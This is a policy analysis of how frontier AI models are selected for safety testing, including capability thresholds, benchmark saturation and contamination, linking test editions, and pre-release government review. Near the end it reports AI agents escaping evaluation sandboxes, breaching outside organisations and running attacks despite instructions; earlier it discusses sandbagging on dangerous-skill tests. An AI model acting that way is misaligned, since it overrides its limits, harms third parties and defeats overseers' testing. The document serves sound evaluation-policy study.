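| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |

On 3 September 2025 the threshold was therefore 130.0, and a year later it was 150.0. The numbers are round because Epoch uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to set its scale.

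The threshold rises in uneven steps. On 12 September 2025 it jumps by 6.6 points, as much as the best models gain in nearly six months at Epoch's estimated rate of 14 points a year. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at 133.0, stops counting as a frontier model that day. Smaller rises will be common, because each new leader on the index raises the threshold a year later, and the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

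Developers can at least predict changes to the threshold, because the models that will set next year's level are already on sale. The threshold should reach about 161.7 on 23 April 2027, a year after GPT-5.5 Pro's release. A regulator could smooth out the jumps by updating the threshold on fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter.

If the regulator had fixed the threshold at 130 in September 2025 and left it there, it would have covered all of the about 70 models that Epoch lists as released between then and 2 August 2026. The lowest score among them is 141.3, for the Chinese model GLM-4.6. Even OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, an older model that nobody would call frontier today, scores 136.8. By late 2026 a threshold of 130 would cover practically every notable new model.

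The moving threshold excludes few models if the regulator applies it on the day of release. All but six of those 70 or so models beat the threshold in force when they came out. Models improve so quickly that one well behind the leader can still beat everything from the year before. A testing body that wanted to review only a handful of models would need a shorter lag or a margin above the threshold.

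If the regulator keeps reapplying the rule after release, however, models drop out quickly. Only about 25 of the same models beat the threshold of 18 November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scores 149.97 and comfortably beat the threshold at release. The model did not change, but it fell out of coverage on 7 August 2026, when the threshold rose to 0.03 points above its score.

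The main weakness of a relative rule is that a model doesn't become safe when better ones come out. If it could help somebody build a weapon in spring, it can still do so in autumn. That may matter less by then, because an attacker would probably use a better model. But if the newer models have strong safeguards and the older one doesn't, the older one would be easier to misuse. Another problem would arise if progress slowed and no model beat the leader for more than a year. The leader would eventually be the only frontier model left, even if a dozen others were nearly as capable.

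The remedy is to keep a separate, absolute threshold for dangerous skills. A model that crossed it would stay covered, whatever its rank, until testers found that the danger had passed. More models would cross this threshold over time, but if they really have the dangerous skill, that is a good reason to cover them.

Any threshold on an index also has to allow for measurement error, so that a legal duty doesn't depend on a small difference in scores. Epoch gives o1-mini a 90% range of 133.0 to 138.0. Its figures also change between editions. Meta's Muse Spark scores 152.6 in one table, just below Gemini 3 Pro, and 154.6 in another, just above it.

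### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by covering companies rather than individual models. In their sample law, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's protections and developers keep changing their systems. A drug maker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. But a bank's failures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many banks as institutions.

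A rule applied to each model separately would also miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with that knowledge, which could be dangerous only in combination.

The best argument offered for using a company's spending, rather than its test results, to decide whether the law covers it is that a company would have a reason not to run a test if a dangerous result brought it under the law. Spending also changes more slowly than the technology, and legislators can follow it without knowing how models work.

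Companies might try to evade the rule by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, because banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected firms as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. They worry more that the rule could miss cheap, dangerous models. They admit to having no very good answer for regulating those behind the frontier if such models spread widely.

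Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of rules based on a company's size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and a rule based on general size might also catch an old, large industrial company that is only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version counts only spending on AI, so it avoids catching the industrial company but could still miss a small developer with an influential model.

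Even after deciding which companies to cover, regulators must decide which of their models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies make disclosures at regular intervals and whenever they make a decision likely to bring a large gain in ability, whether or not they call the result a new model. The same trigger could work for testing.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its rules would apply to a developer that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with one based on capability. Until then, the rules would not cover a strong model that was cheap to train, like DeepSeek's, because a developer has to meet both conditions.

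It would be better to require testing when a developer spends heavily on AI or a model scores above a capability threshold. The spending rule would cover the conduct of the largest companies, including what they do before release, while the capability rule would cover strong models from everyone else.

This choice also determines which small developers are exempt. Hassabis's exemption depends on the model's score, even for start-ups and universities. Inkling-Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, scored 150.2 in July 2026, when the Forum's rule would have put the threshold at 147.5. A score-based rule could cover it even if the company spent too little to meet a billion-dollar spending rule. If the purpose is to find dangerous models, the score is the better basis, and the regulator can help small companies with the cost of testing instead of exempting their models.

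### Open, modified, internal and foreign models

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are often only a few months behind the leaders. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with a score of 152.0, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. The 12-month rule covers GLM-5.2 on release, but a six-month rule would not. A testing body might therefore want a short lag for closed models, whose developers can still fix or withdraw them, and a longer one for open models. The 12-month threshold had also passed GLM-5.2 by November, but by then coverage could no longer stop its release.

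Deciding which modified models to test is harder. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, training it a little further on chosen material, for very little money. Developers can also distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers. Both methods can stay well below any compute or spending threshold. A capability test will catch the resulting model if somebody runs it, but nobody can retest the thousands of variants of a popular open model, most of which are harmless.

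A workable rule would require a new test only when a change to a model is likely to add a dangerous capability or remove a safeguard. The original developer could help by showing testers how the model behaves after it is fine-tuned for harmful purposes. Whoever makes a dangerous change would still be responsible for it, though a regulator may have trouble identifying anonymous hobbyists.

A rule that takes effect when a model is released doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the company's other systems and staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation would define deployment to include internal use. A regulator would then need a way to learn that the model exists. Compute and spending are more useful for this than benchmarks, because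 officials can ask about them before the model is finished.

Hassabis would cover foreign developers' models on the same terms as American ones. A score-based rule makes this possible in principle, because testers can measure a published model without seeing the company's accounts. But testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, they knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release, and they note that laws on data and national security may keep foreign auditors out. The United States could bar untested models from its market, as Hassabis proposes it eventually should, but this would do little to stop people from downloading model files from abroad.

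### The temptation to stay below

Any threshold that triggers duties gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to do this with compute thresholds, and they fear that regulators would respond by auditing training runs, which would be very expensive for both sides and wouldn't improve safety. If the threshold were a benchmark score, a company could stop improving a model slightly early or submit results from a setting that limits how much the model reasons.

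The testing body can give developers less reason to lower a model's score to avoid testing. It could run the benchmarks itself and count the best score under any setting that customers can buy. It could also require testing whenever the upper end of a model's likely score range passes the threshold, so that lowering the score by a point or two makes no difference.

Hassabis answers that companies will want to qualify because being a Frontier Lab would carry prestige. Prestige may be a weak reward for taking on costly duties, but companies have a stronger reason to score well on general benchmarks. They advertise the results, and a developer that deliberately lowered its model's scores would lose customers to rivals.

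Developers have little commercial reason to score well on tests of dangerous skills, because hardly anyone chooses a model for its knowledge of pathogens. A developer could get a low score honestly, by removing that knowledge from the model, or dishonestly, by sandbagging, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

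## Retiring old tests and writing new ones

A low score can also mislead when nobody is trying to deceive the testers, because the test may no longer measure what it was meant to. Hassabis proposes replacing such tests about every three months. To do that, a standards body would have to notice when a test no longer works, write a sound replacement in time, and work out how scores on the old and new tests compare.

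### Signs that a test has worn out

Saturation is the easiest sign to spot. FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and by January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

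The first and last of these scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the questions in between. In January it found faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the grading software, so Epoch could re-mark saved answers, but the other was in the problem's wording, so it had to rerun several models. In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later Epoch released a second version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

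Nineteen of the original 50 problems were faulty. If a model could never get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old set was about 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on that set, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which would then be about 60% of the sound problems. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Much of the apparent gain from 38% to 88% may therefore have come from the corrections, though clearly not all of it.

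Faulty questions matter more as models improve, because the questions a strong model still fails are increasingly the ones that nobody could get right. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects. The model is given the bug report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. By early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that was missing from the task description. In one case they required a function with a particular name, so a correct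 fix failed if it used a different name.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model without inside knowledge that solved every other task would score about 84%, only three points above the record. Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a setting that appeared only in the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. All three could recite the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

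OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review put the figure at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, five months after making it.

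If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them. One reason is that some hidden tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. In 9.4% of all the tasks, this was the fault the engineers picked out most often. Faults can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, so a testing body can't correct an old result by adding or subtracting a few points.

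A test can also run out of hard tasks before any model scores close to 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long human experts take, then fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The curve is only reliable if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even its enlarged collection has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. As a result, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

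With so few failures, the results also depend more on the statistician's choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. If a regulator had set a legal threshold at, say, ten hours, that correction alone could have moved a model below it.

The last sign is that scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The second run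 also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when reasoning was set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the first at maximum reasoning.

TNW adds that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large rise. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates that the company had already tripled Sol's score without altering the model. A testing body should probably use one fixed harness to compare models over time and the best harness it can find to judge danger, because attackers can use the better software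 too.

Tests of dangerous skills wear out in the same ways. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was finding and fixing errors in laboratory instructions 75% of the time, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says that its AI agents, with extra training and help from human experts, surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells continuous testing, so he has a commercial reason to criticize the alternatives, but scores on other tests make his claim plausible.

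### Whether quarterly revision is fast enough

METR's time horizon gives a rough guide to how often a test needs a new edition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows about 1.7-fold between quarterly editions and eightfold between yearly ones. METR's own figures from January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days, or about twofold growth in a quarter and seventeenfold in a year. On either estimate, a yearly test would be badly out of date by the time it was replaced.

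The research organisation RAND reached a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report that language models mostly drafted and RAND staff checked. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They favour benchmarks that are refreshed every month and think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

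The schedule matters less, however, than how far a test's longest tasks exceed what the best model can manage. If they are twice as long, the test lasts about four months, whatever its planned replacement date. To last a year, it needs tasks eight times as long. If the best model can manage 16-hour tasks, the test needs 128-hour tasks, each more than three working weeks, and human experts have to do each one to establish how long it takes. After five doublings, or twenty months, the tasks would take 512 hours, about a full quarter's work for one person. Testers could then no longer time the hardest tasks between quarterly editions.

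A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that building and timing such tasks will get exponentially harder. One of its suggestions is to have AI judges estimate how long a task would take a person. This would save much time, but the estimates would need checking against tasks that people had actually done, and nobody has that data for the longest tasks.

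Age is a poor guide to which tests need replacing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old, but already 42.9% among those less than two years old. A body that retired its oldest tests each quarter would discard some that still work while keeping many that are saturated.

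Haste also makes faulty questions more likely. Three experts independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in August 2024, yet OpenAI still found the faults described above eighteen months later. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers assess each of 286 suspect tasks, a total of 1,430 reviews. AI models can now do much of the first screening, as they did for both OpenAI and Epoch AI, but a testing body that has to deliver a new edition every three months will be tempted to skip the slower human review.

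Quarterly review seems about right, if the body examines every test but replaces only those that show one of the signs above. It could also replace a test between reviews when a single release uses it up, as Astra nearly did with FrontierMath. To do that, it needs a stock of audited, unused questions. Without one, officials reviewing a new model may have only questions that every recent model can answer.

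### Ways of writing new questions

The simplest defence against contamination is to use questions that did not exist when the developer trained the model. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues released in 2024, collects programming contest problems and records the date of each. Testers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends, or compare its results on problems from before and after that date. Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that one contest site published after August 2023, which strongly suggests the models had seen the earlier ones. LiveBench, also released in 2024, takes questions from recent competitions, research papers and news articles. It uses only questions with an objectively correct answer, so testers don't need another AI model to judge the responses.

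Dated questions work well in fields that regularly produce suitable new ones. Software companies disclose newly discovered security flaws every day, so hacking tests could draw on a steady supply. Nobody publishes a monthly set of new problems in weapons-related biology, nor should they. Dated questions also vary in difficulty from month to month, so a falling score might mean only that the questions were harder.

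Testers can also generate variants of a question by changing its names, numbers or setting, if necessary at test time. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school arithmetic problems into templates, and most of the models they tried scored lower on the variants than on the published originals. Variants are easy to produce and can reveal that a model has memorised answers, but not that it has learned how to handle the template. After a while, testers may therefore learn little more from a thousand variants than from ten.

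In adversarial collection, people look for questions that the current best model gets wrong and add them to the test. This keeps the test hard, but it favours odd questions that one model happens to get wrong, and it can leave out easier ones that any useful test should include. If the writers choose questions that Anthropic's model gets wrong, for instance, the test may make that model look weaker than an equally able rival. Using several companies' models to select the questions would reduce this bias.

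Tests with no natural maximum score take longer to saturate. For example, a hacking test can record how much time or money a model needs to break into a realistic network, instead of whether it solves a staged puzzle. Slater wants tests of this kind, and in June the testing company Irregular released a benchmark that measures whether a model can run its own code on another machine, gain higher privileges or reach a restricted network. Realistic environments can also be dangerous, and Slater describes models trying to break out of the isolated systems meant to contain them.

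Mathematicians have gone further and set problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open problems from a list of 652 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets a budget of $300 per problem and has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because the problems are unsolved, there is no answer key that could contain errors or leak. Contamination can still occur later, since new models may train on a solution once someone publishes it.

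Such a test can easily be too hard to be useful. Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%, and the four other systems solved none, so the scores don't show any difference between those four. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low early scores on ARC-AGI-3, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. A safety regime needs questions across the whole range of difficulty, including some that today's models pass and some that they probably won't pass for a year.

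### What repeated rounds can achieve

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) gives a mathematical model of adversarial collection. In each round, developers train a model on the current collection of examples, then people find examples it gets wrong and mix them into the collection for the next round. At the end, all the models vote on each answer. The theory assumes that in every round developers can reduce the error to some small share ε of the current collection, but not reliably any lower.

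Three rounds improve on this a great deal. Suppose ε is 1% and the first collection is representative of everything the developers care about.

1. The first model gets at most 1% of all examples wrong.
2. The second collection consists half of the original examples and half of the first model's errors. The second model gets at most 1% of this mixture wrong, so it can fail at most 2% of either half. The two models therefore share errors on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02%, of all examples.
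3. The third collection has three equal parts, the original examples and each earlier model's errors, and the third model can fail at most 3% of any part. It shares at most 0.03% with the first model and 0.06% with the second, whose own errors may cover 2% of all examples.

The majority is wrong only where at least two models fail, which happens on at most 0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06% = 0.11% of the examples. In general the bound is 11ε², which is far below ε when ε is small.

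After that, progress can stall. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of further rounds guarantees an error below ε²/8. Each new batch of errors makes the older batches a smaller share of the collection, so a later model can fail the old examples again and still get 99% of the collection right. They also simulated the process on a standard dataset of small photographs and another of sentence pairs. The error levelled off above zero in both, although they had set up the data so that a perfect score was possible. A more elaborate design, which runs three such processes in sequence and combines the results, reduces the error to the order of ε³. But it takes nine rounds of collection, and the researchers knew of no real project that had run more than 20.

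These results are about collecting data to train better models, whereas the people running a safety regime want to measure models and may not want them to improve at all. So the theory gives no reason to think that quarterly tests stop working after the third quarter.

Its result on wrong answers does carry over, because it depends on how people select the questions. Suppose 4% of yes-or-no questions have answers assigned at random, and a model genuinely gets 1% of all the questions wrong. It will also fail about half of the random ones, or 2% of the total. Two-thirds of its apparent errors are then faults in the test, so a new edition built from those errors will consist mostly of bad questions. Shirali and colleagues prove that this happens in general once the share of randomly labelled examples exceeds ε. OpenAI's audit found much the same in practice. It looked only at tasks that a strong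 model often failed, and 59.4% of them were faulty. Testers who pick questions because models fail them should therefore audit those questions before anyone relies on the score.

### How secret questions leak

Testers can also use held-out questions to look for contamination. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of the problems, while Epoch AI holds out the rest. A model that had trained on the problems OpenAI can see should do better on those than on the held-out ones. GPT-5.4 Pro did the opposite on Tier 4, solving 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 held-out ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

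Small sets of secret questions can't show much, because when a model solves about half the questions, testers need roughly 190 in each group for a ten-point gap to be statistically significant by the usual test. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of them used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A test can leak even if the testers never show anyone a question, because every score they report gives away some information about the answers. Suppose a secret test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and anyone can submit a sheet of answers and learn how many are right. Changing one answer moves the total up or down by one, so 1,001 submissions reveal the whole key. Someone could also submit 100 random sheets, reverse every answer on the sheets that score below half, and take the majority answer to each question. This works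 less well, but it still gets about 60% of the answers right.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015 and proposed a defence called the Ladder. The organisers announce a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old one. Entrants then learn nothing from small lucky gains. The same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related defence, which adds a little random noise to the reported results.

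Testers of frontier models run the tests themselves, so a developer can't submit its own answers, but it could submit several versions of a model and release whichever one does best. Suppose ten versions would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and the test has 100 questions. If their errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 77% and the lowest about 63%, just by luck. On a test of a dangerous skill, the developer would want the lowest score, and officials would underestimate the danger. Versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller in both cases.

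The testing body can limit this by capping the number of scored versions per edition and recording every result, including those for versions the developer never releases. It could also report results in broad bands instead of exact scores, though developers will want more detail. Whenever testers examine a model over the internet, the questions also pass through the developer's computers, so they stay secret only until their first use unless the developer agrees not to store them and somebody can check.

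### Putting two editions on one scale

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The model scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores alone can't show whether Astra remembered the old vulnerabilities from its training data or the new questions are harder. School examiners face the same problem every year, and they deal with it by linking one edition of a test to the next.

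One of the simplest methods uses a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Someone whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (b) has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and each new edition of a test has its own.

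Anchor items, the questions that both editions share, show how far apart the two zero points are. Suppose the anchor items have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one. The questions haven't changed, so the gap of 1.5 must come from the scales. Testers convert any value on the new scale to the old one by adding 1.5. A model with an ability of 0.8 on the new scale has an ability of 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 on the old one.

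Raw scores would make the same model look less capable on the new edition. If every question in the old edition had a difficulty of 0 on the old scale, the model would get 1/(1 + exp(−2.3)), or 91%, of them right. If all the other questions in the new edition had a difficulty of 0 on the new scale, it would get 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%, of those right. Its score would fall by 22 points with no change in its ability. An official who cleared models scoring below 75% on a test of weapons knowledge would have stopped this model in one quarter and cleared it in the next.

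Linking fails if the anchor items leak. Suppose the items end up in developers' training data, so models find them easier and the items' average difficulty on the new scale comes out at −1.0. The shift becomes 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0. If the other questions still put the model at 0.8, testers will convert this to 2.8 and overstate its ability by 0.5. The error affects every model that takes the new edition, including models that weren't trained on the leaked questions. If the danger threshold were 2.5 on the old scale, testers would wrongly place this model above it, because its correct score is 2.3.

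Testers can often catch the fault by looking at the anchor items one by one. If only half of them leaked, those would show a shift of 2.5 and the rest a shift of 1.5, and testers could drop the leaked ones. If all of them leaked equally, none would stand out. A better check is to run an old model on both editions. An unaltered model's ability can't have changed, and it can't have trained on questions that leaked after its training. If it stood at 1.2 on the old scale and stands at −0.3 on the new one, the true shift is 1.5. Companies withdraw their old models, so the testing body would need to keep stored copies or use open models.

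Epoch AI relies on the same principle for its Capabilities Index. Most of the benchmarks it combines share no questions, but many models have been tested on several of them, and these shared models connect the scales. For FrontierMath, the 31 Tier 4 problems that Epoch left unchanged could serve as anchor items between the two versions.

The Rasch model also assumes that all the questions measure one ability. An AI model may be excellent at calculating chemical yields and poor at working out why an experiment failed. If the new edition has more questions about failed experiments, the AI model will seem to have got worse, and no single shift can correct that. Using a separate scale for each skill, and keeping the mix of topics steady within each scale, would be safer.

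Even sound linking is only approximate, because so few frontier models exist. School examiners can estimate a question's difficulty from thousands of pupils, but with 50 models and 20 anchor items, the shift would have a standard error of at least 0.09. If each edition is linked only to the one before it, random errors accumulate to about 0.18 after four quarters. Leaks are worse because they all bias the results in the same direction. A leak like the one above in every quarter would overstate ability by 2.0 within a year. The testing body can avoid the accumulation by linking every edition directly to one reserved set of questions, but using that set every quarter makes it more likely to leak.

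## Reviewing a model in the thirty days before release

Hassabis's plan and the federal government's voluntary review both allow testers up to 30 days before a model's release. In that time, testers have to get access to the model, test it and tell the developer what they found. If the developer then changes something, the testers have to test the model again.

### What the American government does now

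President Trump set up the federal review with an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early.

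The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If the public release comes a month later, the developer has that month to fix whatever the review found. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking. It also gives officials no power to require a licence.

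On 3 August, two days after the deadline, the White House said it had finished the framework. It did not disclose the document, the measures or the start date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would not name the participants, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

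Some secrecy is reasonable. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. But officials could publish the timetable, the rule for which models are covered and a way to dispute findings without revealing the test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets and applies the threshold. It suggests that federally funded research centres check the assessments, but accepts that this would take extra time.

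The voluntary order didn't stop the administration from improvising either. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its models, which began the June freeze, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and, since May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and developers supply versions with weaker safeguards. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvão, 2026) adds that CAISI can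 also test models after release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI patched vulnerabilities CAISI had found in earlier work.

CAISI's current state is less clear. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported in November that the centre, renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing assessments and had only an acting director. HeadTopics reposts other outlets' news, so the report needs confirmation.

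### Agreeing access and fixing the version

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's testing body, has been more open about its methods. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* predates February 2025, so the models it describes were much weaker than today's, but the procedure still makes sense.

UK AISI asks developers for two versions of a model. Testers need a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, to find out what the model can do. They also need the version with the safeguards customers will meet, to find out whether those safeguards stop people from using those capabilities. Testers also want to fine-tune the model, see the developer's own results and talk to its engineers. In return, UK AISI restricts information about each model to a named list of staff and uses code names for the companies. It also asks developers to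 guarantee that they won't log the test questions.

An access agreement should specify how fast testers can use the model as well as when they can start, because access that is too slow is of little use. Some testers now get days instead of weeks, and often share a single connection with strict usage limits, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. On Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated company network, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) over 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ten such runs at once would need about 47 million tokens an hour.

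The developer then has to identify the exact version under review, because versions with the same name can perform differently. UK AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use, on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten about a month later. The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a reader who knew only the name could easily apply the first result to the newer version.

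Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version that is similar enough to the final one. Nobody has settled how similar it must be. A sensible precaution would be to repeat a small set of tests on the final version, and the larger tests if the results differ noticeably from the proxy's.

### Isolating the tests

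To test whether a model can break into computers, testers have to give it tools and something to attack. If the test environment is connected to the internet, the model may attack somebody else's computers instead.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later confirmed this, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own evaluations. A configuration mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the open internet.

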